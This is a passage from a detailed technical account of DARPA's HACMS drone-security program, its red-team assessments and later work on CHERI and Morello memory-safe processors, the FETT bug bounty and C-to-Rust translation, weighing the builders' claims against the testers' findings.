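To specify security, the team first had to decide what the operator may do. They assumed that an authorized user can give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to limit in advance what the military may do with its own drone. They also accepted that nobody can rule out radio jamming, so their requirements cover only messages that arrive. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved three properties in Phase 1:

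- The software is memory-safe.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- If a well-formed, authenticated message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The second property rules out a quadcopter that obeys a stranger's command to stop its motors, and the third rules out one that ignores every message. But "eventually" sets no deadline for the motor controller to act on a message. A drone could take ten minutes to obey a command to turn and still satisfy the property, even though the delay could cause a crash. The team's own requirements included timely execution, which is a stronger condition.

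The memory-safety proof can't have covered all of the autopilot's software when Phase 1 ended, around the beginning of 2014. Later that year, Hickey and colleagues reported that the autopilot still used a 10,000-line C++ library to combine sensor readings. The early proof can have covered only the software outside that library, and on a processor without memory protection, a fault in the library could have damaged any other task's data. The researchers planned to replace the library, and by the end of the program they had rewritten all the flight-control functions in Ivory.

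In Phase 2, when the quadcopter received its mission computer, the argument that it would reject unauthorized commands came to depend partly on how its software components were arranged. One component held the cryptographic keys and checked messages. It was the only component connected to the driver for the flight computer, so a command from the radio or the camera software had to pass through it. No other component could access its memory, so the keys could leak only if this component released them. The team had to trust the kernel, the configuration and this one fairly small component, but not the Linux system that ran the camera. They also assumed that the cryptography was strong and correctly implemented.

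In *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, McKenna (2017) quotes Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had proved that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The proofs support a narrower claim, because they covered only particular properties and no theorem connected all the steps from the design to the aircraft.

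### Four steps for the helicopter

The researchers could replace most of a hobby drone's software, but rewriting a military helicopter's software from scratch would have been much harder to justify. The Little Bird's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. The helicopter's flight computer ran a single 20,000-line C program that repeated its tasks 50 times a second. When Boeing moved this program to VxWorks during HACMS, it grew to about 40,000 lines.

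HACMS researchers said their approach was like reinforcing an old building against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the approach with a simplified version of the work on the mission computer.

1. **One virtual machine.** The engineers put the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer, so the old programs could run largely as before. This step alone adds no security, because an attacker who breaks into one part of the old software can still reach all the others. It only makes the next step possible.

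2. **Several virtual machines.** The engineers then divided the software. One virtual machine handled communication with the ground station, and another handled the camera and the navigation based on it. A separate component running directly on seL4 gave both access to the network. The engineers had to keep the connections between these parts narrow, since every unnecessary channel weakens the isolation. Smaller parts isolate faults better but require more redesign and spend more time communicating.

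3. **Native components.** Next they replaced the virtual machine for ground communication with components that run directly on seL4. They wrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software in Ivory. This removed a complete copy of Linux from the security-critical part of the system and left much less code for an attacker to target. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine because rewriting it would have cost more than it was worth.

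4. **Overall assessment.** Finally, they considered what would happen if each part failed. The network component was ordinary C code, but all its traffic was encrypted, so an attacker who controlled it could alter or inject packets without producing a valid command. The engineers expected the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities. An attacker there could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check the data before using it.

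The helicopter was rebuilt in stages. Boeing had seL4 and its support for virtual machines running on the helicopter's hardware in March 2014, and the Little Bird flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015. In May 2016, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), the flight computer was still to be rebuilt in the final phase. On that computer, the engineers rewrote the input and output components and the outer control loop in Ivory but kept VxWorks. McKenna reports that in the final mission computer, the camera software and the program that recorded flight data each had their own partition and their own copy of Linux.

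Boeing's engineers, who came from its defense business as well as its research division, did most of this work. Cofer and colleagues say the engineers did all of the re-engineering, although they also mention some support from the researchers. Their work is good evidence that aircraft developers can use the tools, but the engineers had the tools' inventors as project partners, which most companies would not.

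### What an architecture can enforce

An architecture can enforce rules about which components may communicate. It can block the program that records flight data from communicating with the flight computer, or route every command through the component that checks credentials. Engineers can establish such rules without examining the isolated components' code, however large it is. A few verified parts could therefore protect an aircraft that still contained Linux.

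Rules about the content of permitted messages are harder to enforce. The Little Bird's camera can lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its position, and the helicopter then circles that point. The camera software is therefore allowed to influence the flight, and seL4 cannot stop it from reporting the wrong position. The mission manager can reject an impossible position, but a false position two miles away may look reasonable.

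*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two further limits. The approach is less useful if the architecture changes while the system runs. It is also less useful if security depends on many trusted components or on very large ones, because engineers then have to verify how those components behave and interact, which is the expensive work they had hoped to avoid.

### Geofencing as a verified monitor

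In Phase 3 the researchers added geofencing to both aircraft. A geofence is a monitor that overrides other software when the aircraft is about to leave a defined area, whether the cause is a successful attack or an ordinary bug. Fisher and colleagues report that the researchers proved the Little Bird's geofencing software functionally correct, along with a module that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. The researchers relied on seL4 to protect both from tampering.

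A monitor can be much simpler than the software it limits. Suppose a helicopter flies straight toward the boundary at speed v, can slow down by b meters per second every second, and checks its position every ε seconds. If it does not speed up between checks, it may safely continue as long as its distance d from the boundary satisfies

d > vε + v²/(2b).

The first term is how far the aircraft flies before the next check, and the second is its stopping distance. At 30 meters per second, with b = 3 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 15 + 150 = 165 meters. The monitor needs no information about the camera's destination or the reason for it.

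The guarantee depends on this model of the helicopter's movement. If a strong tailwind reduces b to 2, the helicopter needs 240 meters and crosses the boundary by up to 75 meters, even though the monitor's code follows its specification exactly. *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes how Carnegie Mellon University researchers dealt with such errors on several HACMS vehicles, including the quadcopter and the Little Bird. They prove that a controller is safe in a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. A tool then derives a condition for whether the vehicle still behaves as the model predicts, and a second tool turns it into code that checks the condition during operation. If the condition fails, the vehicle switches to a fail-safe mode, because the safety proof may no longer apply.

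A monitor also needs accurate sensors, because a geofence that receives a false position will guard the wrong area. The Carnegie Mellon researchers therefore compared measurements that should agree. On ground vehicles, for example, they checked the GPS position against the distance measured at the wheels. They treated a difference larger than the sensors' normal error as a sign of manipulation.

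## What the HACMS red team tried and found

Three organizations made up the red team that attacked the HACMS vehicles. Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, led the work, and Oxford University contributed a model checker. Assured Information Security, which also tests classified systems for the US government, did most of the attacking. The team's public account is Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017).

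The red team's job was to measure the vehicles' security and help the researchers improve it. After each assessment, the team gave the researchers a list of the weaknesses it had found, and they worked on these in the next phase. Cofer and colleagues, who built the aircraft software, call the attackers "friendly adversaries".

### The threat model

The red team had access to almost everything the builders knew, including the design documents, architecture models, formal analysis results, source code and compiled programs. Few real attackers would start with so much information, and not having to reconstruct the design let the team do more in its six weeks.

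HACMS excluded five things, at least at first:

- Physical access. The early tests covered only remote attacks.
- Faulty hardware. The researchers assumed that the processors and other devices worked correctly.
- Jamming. The aircraft only had to follow a set procedure when it lost contact.
- Stolen identity. Someone who obtains the operator's credentials counts as the operator, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defense.
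- Broken cryptography. This included mistakes in implementing it and keys that someone could guess.

The most questionable exclusion is cryptography. A drone that takes its orders by radio depends on its radio protocol, which engineers can implement well or badly, though they can't prevent jamming. According to Draper Laboratory, HACMS also left many other aspects of communications security out of scope.

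### The original aircraft

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the unmodified vehicles. In February 2013 Trustworthy Systems reported that the attackers had taken control of all the program's research platforms. They connected to the quadcopter during a flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised. The manufacturer had probably worried more about the owner losing control of the quadcopter than about a stranger taking it over.

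The attackers broke into the Little Bird helicopter in less than an hour. Its weaknesses were in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose. DARPA recalls that Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune to attack.

### Phase 1: remote attacks

Around the end of 2013, the air team delivered its rebuilt quadcopter. The red team had another six weeks, this time to disrupt the aircraft by radio, and could not break in. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA thought the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

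The comparison with the original slightly favors the new software because the rebuilt quadcopter lacked some of the old functions, including about a fifth of its GPS waypoint navigation. A program with fewer functions gives attackers fewer potential targets.

The attackers could not break in, but they did find flaws during the program. Draper says that the assessments at the end of each phase and regular contact with the builders exposed many further vulnerabilities, which the builders then removed. For example, an early version of the quadcopter's communication software was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. The replayed message has valid credentials, so a rule that rejects messages without them doesn't necessarily stop it.

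A person noticed the replay flaw while preparing a formal analysis. Draper and Oxford then showed that their own tools, which translate programs into models and search them, could also find it. But these tools were not ready to analyze a whole vehicle. In the assessment Draper describes in most detail, the tools verified a program that makes lights blink. Oxford's checker could handle trillions of states, but two 32-bit variables alone have 2^64 combinations, or about 18 million trillion. The results on the vehicles therefore come mainly from human testers.

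### Phase 2: an attacker on board

In Phase 2 the red team again had six weeks and all the source code, and it again failed to break in remotely. The builders had also given the team administrator rights on the Linux system that ran the camera software, to simulate an earlier successful attack on it. This let the team run any program on the same computer as the components that checked commands and passed them to the flight computer.

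The red team still could not get out of its partition or interfere with the flight. In one test, it launched a full attack from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. The attack destroyed the camera application, but all the functions needed for flight continued to work.

This test is the most informative. Linux and the camera software are large and unverified, so a patient attacker would probably find a way into them, and the red team started with that access. The test also provides evidence where the proofs were weak, because seL4's isolation theorems apparently did not cover its virtual-machine version, and so nobody had fully proved the isolation that the red team was attacking.

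### Prepared attacks in 2017

For the final phase, HACMS relaxed its rule about physical access. The new scenarios involved a disloyal mechanic who brings malware on board and a camera that arrives from the supplier with malware already in it.

In February 2017 the Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot who never touched the controls. For the first attack, the red team wrote a virus and delivered it through the USB port where the helicopter stores its flight data. McKenna reports that in the original software, the virus spread from the data recorder to the camera and made the camera fold itself away, so the helicopter had to abort its mission. In the rebuilt version, the virus never got beyond the data recorder.

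The second attack used malicious camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace, and it also failed. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

The team ran a similar comparison with the quadcopter. On an insecure version, the attackers broke in through the camera software, replaced the encryption keys and took over the aircraft from their own ground station. On the secure version, they could still disrupt the camera but could not reach the keys or the flight controls.

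Using the same attack on two versions of an aircraft is a good way to show that the redesign made the difference, but it is poorly suited to finding unknown flaws because the attackers have chosen their route beforehand. The six-week assessments are better evidence about unknown flaws.

### What the red team concluded

The red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic errors or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the final phase. The HACMS tools were designed to exclude these classes of flaw. Draper judged that the final vehicles could withstand "most forms of attack", and that few systems already in service, even hardened ones, could do so equally well.

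Draper also states that vulnerabilities remained. Some specifications did not express what people wanted. The red team found ways to violate the geofence on one of the air vehicles and to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles. The ground vehicle's software relied on a poor model of how fast the vehicle could slow down. Code may follow its specification perfectly and the vehicle may still crash if the braking model is wrong, or cross a geofence if the specification ignores a tailwind.

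The vehicles' communications fared worse. The red team found critical vulnerabilities there in the final vehicles that corresponded to nearly every critical communications weakness it had found in the original ones. Draper does not count this against the HACMS tools, since nobody had claimed that they provided proven cryptographic protection. That is fair to the tools, but the vulnerabilities still matter to anyone who flies the aircraft. The air team had proved that the quadcopter drops messages without valid credentials, but this keeps attackers out only if they cannot forge, steal or reuse the credentials.

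Draper's third concern was that non-experts might misuse the tools. They could not always tell what a tool had verified, so they might build an insecure system and believe it was protected. This was awkward for HACMS because its ground team had developed its tools specifically for non-experts.

The builders describe the outcome more favorably. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. They quote the red team's praise but not its warning about communications. Their statement is hard to reconcile with Draper's report unless one excludes communications and does not count the geofence violation as an exploitable vulnerability. Draper's report is safer to rely on because the builders were describing their own work.

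### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021, four years after HACMS ended, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and let anyone there try to break into it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* cites program manager Ray Richards as saying that nobody succeeded. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly to comply with safety rules. The Aerospace Village, the part of the convention that hosted the challenge, also scheduled a talk by Darren Cofer titled "Steal This Drone".

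The challenge brought in people from outside the program for the first time, and some of them may have been very skilled. But the magazine does not report how many took part, how long they had or whether they studied the source code beforehand. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the quadcopter had a usable flaw, and that the visitors had a 5 percent chance of finding it. By the formula for failed attacks, their failure lowers the probability to

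0.2 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.192,

or about 19 percent. The numbers are invented, but any short test by people who are new to a system will have a similarly small effect.

### Later accounts

People simplified the story as they retold it. The builders' final report, *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), claimed that their software was provably secure against "many classes of cyber-attack". After DEF CON, Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable", though the same article said attackers could still break into the camera software. Gernot Heiser (2021) told seL4's mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively".

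DARPA's account from 2025 is the most dramatic. The table compares it with the earlier sources.

| Subject | DARPA in 2025 | Earlier sources |
|---|---|---|
| People on board the helicopter | Two test pilots, whose lives DARPA was willing to risk | One safety pilot on the flight in February 2017 |
| The attack in flight | The red team tried to hack the helicopter | The red team had written the USB virus in advance |
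| Damage | No operational impact | Some subsystems compromised |
| Confinement to the camera's partition | Mathematically guaranteed | Apparently no security theorem for the kernel's virtual-machine version |
| Security at the end | Nobody has yet hacked the system | Critical flaws in communications, a violated geofence |

DARPA may be describing a different flight, which could explain some of these differences. The Little Bird has room for two pilots and flew several times during the program. It is also unclear whether anyone attacked the helicopter live. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that for the attack through the camera, the red team had administrator rights in the camera's partition and access to all external communication. That would have allowed a live attack, but Cofer and colleagues call this part of the test a simulated attack through the supply chain.

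The disagreement about damage depends on what counts as an operation. The helicopter flew safely, so nothing important had happened from the pilot's perspective, but losing the camera might matter to a crew sent to film something.

The problems in the last two rows are more serious. "Mathematically guaranteed" presents a test result as a mathematical proof. The claim that nobody has hacked the system leaves out the critical vulnerabilities that DARPA's own contractor reported in the final vehicles in 2017. The 2025 account does not mention these vulnerabilities at all.

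### Objections to the tests

A single team carried out all the long assessments, which may limit how much their results show. The team had broken into every original vehicle, which suggests it was competent, but the helicopter took less than an hour. Success against such an easy target shows little about the team's chance of finding a subtle flaw in software that specialists had spent years hardening. The builders also worked closely with the team and kept repairing what it found, so by the last phase the vehicles were well prepared for this team's methods and perhaps less so for another team's.

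The red team also had only six weeks, which is generous for a commercial test but short for a government that wants to attack a military helicopter. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, so its kernel probably contained the critical cache flaw that seL4's developers did not announce until July 2026. The attackers may have had no way to trigger it, but a serious flaw can evidently survive many years of expert attention.

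Complete access to the source code partly makes up for the red team's limited time, as do the administrator rights in Phase 2, which saved the team the work of breaking into Linux, but neither helps with a flaw that takes months to understand.

Outsiders also can't easily check the results. Draper's published report summarizes the attacks in about a page and leaves the details to separate assessment reports, which may not be public. Without those, readers can't tell which attacks the team tried, how long it spent on each or what the critical communications flaws would have allowed an enemy to do. Other researchers can search the quadcopter's open-source software for flaws themselves, but not Boeing's proprietary software for the Little Bird.

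### Valid commands that cause harm

None of the tests covered an attacker who sends the aircraft a valid command. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines this case. An attacker who controls the ground station, such as a disgruntled employee, can send commands with the right credentials and in the right format. If the attacker tells a drone to open its parachute while it is climbing, some widely used flight software will do so, contrary to its documentation.

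The paper describes two other kinds of harmful command. One kind changes a drone's settings to values that are each permitted but are dangerous together. The other exploits errors in how a drone stores its route. One pilot ran into such an error without any attacker, when a drone stopped following its new mission and began to behave as if it were on the previous one.

The difference from HACMS is easy to state. Let c be a command and x the state of the aircraft, including its height and speed. The HACMS researchers required that

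accepted(c) ⇒ authentic(c) ∧ well-formed(c).

Amorim and colleagues add a third condition:

accepted(c, x) ⇒ authentic(c) ∧ well-formed(c) ∧ safe(c, x).

Opening the parachute may be right during a fall but disastrous during a climb, so checking the message alone can't determine whether the command is safe.

Cofer and colleagues knew that a valid command could destroy the aircraft, and they deliberately allowed such commands. Amorim and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the HACMS model assumes that only malformed messages cause trouble. Allowing valid but destructive commands was a decision about who should have authority, and a proof cannot show whether that decision was correct.

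The newer design puts a monitor in front of the flight software to check every command against a set of rules. An attacker who also controlled the drone's network software could send commands around the monitor, so the researchers use seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the flight software, much as HACMS isolated the camera. The monitor is still needed because, without it, the flight software would execute a harmful command that arrived by the proper route.

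The researchers tried the design with two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, and the monitor detected all three kinds of attack. The monitor delayed each message by about a quarter of a millisecond. Isolation added more delay, raising the average with PX4 from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, which they consider acceptable and expect to reduce. With ArduPilot, the complete design needed more than twice the memory of the original.

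All of these tests took place in simulation. The researchers chose the three attacks and designed the rules to stop them, so the perfect score shows that the monitor enforces its rules, but not that the rules cover every harmful command. Someone still has to work out which combinations are dangerous among the more than 300 commands in MAVLink, the protocol that both autopilots use, and the about 200 PX4 settings that the ground station can change during operation.

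Strict rules can also do harm. Amorim and colleagues mention a skilled operator who tries to open the parachute at a forbidden moment to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash, a command the monitor would refuse. They say engineers can adjust the rules to suit the operators' experience. That makes sense for a company with its own pilots, but it also gives a dishonest engineer a way to tamper with the rules.

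By its final phase, HACMS had adopted one restriction of this kind, the geofence. It is far simpler than rules for hundreds of commands, but the red team still found a way to violate it.

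## Memory-safe processors and languages

The HACMS researchers made the quadcopter's flight software memory-safe by rewriting it in the Ivory language. Most existing software would cost too much to rewrite by hand. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) estimates that open-source projects alone contain more than 12 billion lines of C and C++. DARPA has paid for two alternatives: processors that check memory accesses while a program runs, and tools that translate old C programs into Rust.

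### How CHERI checks a pointer

A pointer is the address of something in memory. In the drone's faulty radio routine, the pointer to the 64-byte buffer gives the address of the first byte but not where the buffer ends, so when a 200-byte message arrives, an ordinary processor writes all 200 bytes.

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began work on CHERI in 2010. A CHERI processor replaces pointers with capabilities, an idea from the 1970s that seL4 also uses. seL4's capabilities control what a program may ask the kernel to do, whereas a CHERI processor checks a capability at every memory access.

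On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits. Half of them hold the address, and the rest hold the compressed bounds of a memory region and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. A separate one-bit validity tag shows whether the capability is genuine. Programs cannot set this tag. If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the hardware clears the tag, and the result can no longer be used to access memory. A program can derive a new capability from one it already has, but only with the same or narrower bounds and permissions.

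Suppose the drone's buffer starts at address 1000. Its capability then covers the addresses from b = 1000 up to, but not including, t = 1064. The processor allows the program to write k bytes at address a only if the tag is set, the capability permits writing, and

b ≤ a and a + k ≤ t.

The first 64 bytes of the message pass this check. The 65th would go to address 1064, and since 1064 + 1 is greater than 1064, the processor raises an error before the write. The programmer has recompiled the routine without correcting it. As with Rust, the program may then stop.

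Bounds do not stop a program from using memory after releasing it. The system may have given the same 64 bytes to another part of the program, perhaps to store a key, and an old capability for the buffer would still have a valid tag and the right bounds. CHERI systems therefore quarantine released memory until they have searched the program's memory for capabilities that point to it and cleared their tags. This protection, called temporal safety, takes time and memory. It also does not cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because that memory is reused too often.

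### From a research project to Morello

Watson and colleagues list contracts under four DARPA programs, one of them the hardware program SSITH. The money paid for prototypes on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. According to Microsoft (2022), the most advanced of these ran at 50 MHz and was roughly equivalent to a mid-1990s processor. Microsoft also wrote that the obstacle to going further is that software companies do not want to change their code for a processor that nobody sells, and chip makers do not want to sell a processor that has no software.

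In 2019 the British government tried to break this deadlock with the Digital Security by Design program. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, puts the government's contribution at £70 million and private co-investment at over £238 million, about twice the target. The chip designer Arm used the program to build Morello, a prototype with four 2.5 GHz cores. Arm adapted it from the Neoverse N1, a processor cloud companies use in their servers. With Morello, researchers could run complete operating systems and desktop software on CHERI at realistic speeds, and more than 40 companies tried it.

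### What the Morello proof covers

A processor's instruction set defines what each instruction does. A mistake in the instruction set would appear in every chip that uses it and would be hard to repair after manufacture. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI therefore proved a property of Morello's instruction set while Arm was still designing it, as they describe on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

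Roughly, the theorem states that no program can gain authority it did not start with. Let R(s) be the set of capabilities that software can obtain when the processor is in state s, by loading them from memory it can reach or by narrowing others. If ordinary execution takes the processor from s to s′, then

R(s′) ⊆ R(s).

This guarantee holds for any code, including code an attacker has written. It ends when control passes to another security domain, for example when a program calls the operating system, because the other domain has its own capabilities.

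The researchers reduced the theorem to two properties of single instructions. An instruction must derive every capability it writes from its inputs by permitted operations, and it must have a capability with the right bounds and permissions for every memory access. If every instruction has both properties, so does any sequence of instructions.

Arm's definition of the Morello instruction set is 62,000 lines long, and its translation into Isabelle is 210,000. Tools generated about 37,000 lines of the proof, and the researchers wrote 8,600 by hand, along with 8,900 for the abstract model and proof tools. The main proof took two people 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation. That is much less than the 11 person-years spent on seL4, but the Morello researchers proved one security property, while the seL4 researchers proved full functional correctness. The Morello researchers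 found three errors in Arm's definition that would have violated the property, and Arm fixed them before making the chip.

The proof does not cover the chip's circuits. The researchers consider verifying hardware of that size beyond the state of the art. They also left out timing and the interaction of several cores. They assumed that the mapping between virtual and physical memory stays fixed, so users still have to trust the operating system that manages it. UKRI's evaluation credits the program with "formal verification of the Arm Morello platform", a broader claim than the researchers proved. In 2025, *Morello-Cerise* added a proof that software components on Morello can securely encapsulate their data.

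### How many past flaws CHERI would stop

Microsoft's security team reviewed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) concluded that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. Microsoft attributes about 70 percent of its security flaws to memory safety, so that is roughly 47 percent of all its security flaws. The estimate is theoretical because the team judged old flaws against a design and did not rerun every attack.

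In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar estimate for 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels. At least two people examined each vulnerability.

| How the flaw shows itself | Flaws | Stopped with temporal safety | Stopped without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | 94 | 94 |
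| Use of memory after its release | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Anything else | 172 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 439 | 267 (61%) | 154 (35%) |

The lower figure is the realistic one for now. CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI, provides temporal safety for ordinary programs but not for its own kernel. A kernel allocates and releases memory so often that Li and colleagues are not sure there is a practical way to provide temporal safety there.

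In a comparison of CHERI and Rust on 234 vulnerabilities in Linux device drivers, Rust would have stopped 84 percent, and CHERI would have stopped 70 percent with temporal safety or 38 percent without it. Rust's stricter rules also exclude errors such as releasing the same memory twice. But a mistake in an "unsafe" block of Rust can expose a program's entire memory, while CHERI would still check the bounds of each access.

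The benefit also depends on the kind of software. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, examined ten years of reports on seven database systems. They attributed about 8 percent of reported bugs, and 6 percent of registered vulnerabilities, to memory-safety errors. They used a language model to classify the reports and regard the figures as estimates. Still, the share is far below Microsoft's 70 percent, so a database company might reasonably spend its security budget elsewhere.

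### Speed and porting

CHERI slows programs down mainly because capabilities are twice as large as ordinary pointers. Processors move data between memory and cache in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. One block holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so a program that mostly follows pointers uses the cache less efficiently.

Published measurements of the performance loss vary widely. Watson and colleagues report a loss of 5.7 percent at best on part of a standard set of test programs, using an FPGA version that they retuned after the chip's design was final. They estimate that a mature processor would lose 2 to 3 percent. Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran six database systems on the actual Morello chip and found losses of 20 to 60 percent. Databases are a hard case because they use many pointers, and Morello is a first attempt based on a processor that Arm had optimized for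 64-bit addresses. The database figures are still more informative for a buyer than the estimate for a mature processor, because they were measured on an existing chip.

The same researchers tested Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which commercial processors already have. It added about 10 percent overhead and required fewer changes to the software, but it can miss errors because a wrong pointer may have the right tag by chance.

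Most application code needs few changes for CHERI. In a 2021 study, CHERI's developers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in three staff months and changed 0.026 percent of them, or about 1,600 lines. The FreeBSD kernel required changes to 1.4 percent of its lines. The systems that run Java and JavaScript programs are even harder to adapt. As of 2024, the main ones had not been adapted, and neither had the Firefox and Chromium browsers.

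These remaining programs are essential on a phone. This helps explain why UKRI's evaluation calls the work of updating a whole software ecosystem prohibitive, even though it reports that CHERI requires minimal changes to code. The funding program's original plan was for Arm to put CHERI into its standard designs, from which it would spread to phones. According to the evaluation, this is unlikely in the medium term, and CHERI will probably reach the market first in small processors for embedded devices, where one company often controls all the software. When the evaluators finished in July 2025, three companies had announced such processors, but no product was in use.

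### The FETT bug bounty

DARPA began its own hardware security program, System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH), in 2017. The program's goal was to protect against seven classes of weakness, including memory errors, code injection and leaks of information. DARPA's *SSITH Technology* describes four designs:

- SRI and Cambridge used CHERI.
- Lockheed Martin added circuits beside the main processor that watch its instructions for signs of an attack.
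- MIT built enclaves, protected areas in which a program can run even if the operating system is hostile.
- The University of Michigan's Morpheus encrypts pointers and keeps changing the keys, so that anything an attacker learns soon becomes useless.

From July to October 2020, DARPA opened these designs to attack in its first bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It was called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). The security company Synack supplied the attackers from its community of researchers. They worked on processors emulated on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, each with a complete set of software. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that over 580 researchers spent more than 13,000 hours on more than 980 processors. The processor count includes every cloud copy of each design.

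The researchers found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven rated critical and three rated high on a standard severity scale. DARPA's results announcement says that the teams fixed four during the contest and that the researchers then checked those fixes, but DARPA's contest website says the teams fixed three. The teams left the rest for the program's final phase or for later work.

The 13,000 hours of effort averaged about 22 hours per person, and newcomers to an unfamiliar processor spend much of that time learning how it works. By contrast, the HACMS red team had six weeks for each assessment. A crowd can make up for limited time per person with variety, because hundreds of people will try more kinds of attack than one team would.

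The published totals are also weak evidence about any single design. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA-Funded Project Demonstrates Security of Puzzle-Protected Computer Processor* cites two Michigan researchers as saying that 525 people tested Morpheus and none broke it. Without knowing how many hours each person spent on Morpheus, a reader cannot tell whether it was stronger than the other designs or less attractive to attack. Watson and colleagues mention a crowd-sourced test of CHERI sponsored by DARPA, apparently FETT, that found two vulnerabilities in the software CHERI has to trust.

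### Programs written by the attackers

The contest offered two ways to attack. DARPA supplied applications with known weaknesses that attackers could exploit on an unprotected processor. It also challenged attackers to write their own vulnerable programs and exploit them in ways the SSITH teams had claimed were impossible. According to program manager Keith Rebello, most of the bug reports came from the second approach.

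This is probably because the teams had built their processors to stop the weaknesses in the supplied applications. These applications are still useful as a control, like the unmodified HACMS vehicles, but they cover only the cases their developers thought of.

A processor's security claim applies to all programs. It has the form

for every program P with a weakness of class W, no attacker can exploit that weakness.

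A dozen supplied applications test this claim for only twelve choices of P. A single counterexample refutes it, so attackers who are allowed to write P themselves can search for one directly. Csmith tested compilers in a similar way, by generating random programs. If DARPA had offered only its own applications, it would have received fewer reports and might have concluded that the processors were safer than they were.

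Giving attackers this advantage is realistic for a general-purpose processor, which will run programs that its designers never see, some of them written by hostile people. It is less realistic for a drone that runs only its manufacturer's software. The open challenge also forced the teams to state their claims precisely enough for an outsider to contradict them. Rebello said that it drove several teams to document their security frameworks rigorously.

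### Flaws between layers

Most of the critical vulnerabilities arose where the new hardware interacted with the operating system and with firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes one example, in which an attacker compromised the firmware that monitored security and stole the Linux password manager from a protected enclave.

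Such flaws are easy to miss because each layer can meet its own specification. As with the contracts on the HACMS aircraft, the firmware has to guarantee what the hardware assumes, but neither team's work includes checking that it does. The hardware team may never have written its assumption down, or the firmware team may have read it differently. AGREE could check the HACMS contracts only because engineers had put them all into one model. After FETT, DARPA saw a need for verification methods that span hardware, firmware and software.

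Morello's proof assumes that the operating system manages memory correctly. Its designers hope to use capabilities to divide a program into compartments, so that a hostile library cannot read the rest of the program's data. Watson and colleagues point out that this changes the adversary from an imperfect programmer to a malicious one. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) showed that flaws in both operating systems let hostile code leave its compartment, even if the hardware worked perfectly. The hostile code never forged a capability, so the theorem about Morello remains true.

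### Translating C into Rust

New hardware protects only those who buy it. In 2024 DARPA started a program called Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR) to change the software instead. DARPA (2024) said at the launch that the Department of Defense has many long-lived systems in languages like C, and that large language models might make it possible to rewrite them at scale. TRACTOR combines these models with program-analysis tools. Its goal, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust programmer would produce. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one of the teams, from four universities in the United States and Britain, received $5 million.

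The style requirement matters for security. The drone's C routine receives a pointer and a length n, but does not specify that the buffer has 64 bytes. To produce safe Rust, a translator has to work out from the rest of the code how large the buffer is and which part of the program is responsible for releasing the memory. It can avoid this by marking the whole routine "unsafe", but the result would be C in Rust syntax, with the same overflow. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) notes that Rust's protection also depends on whether the libraries a program uses contain unsafe code.

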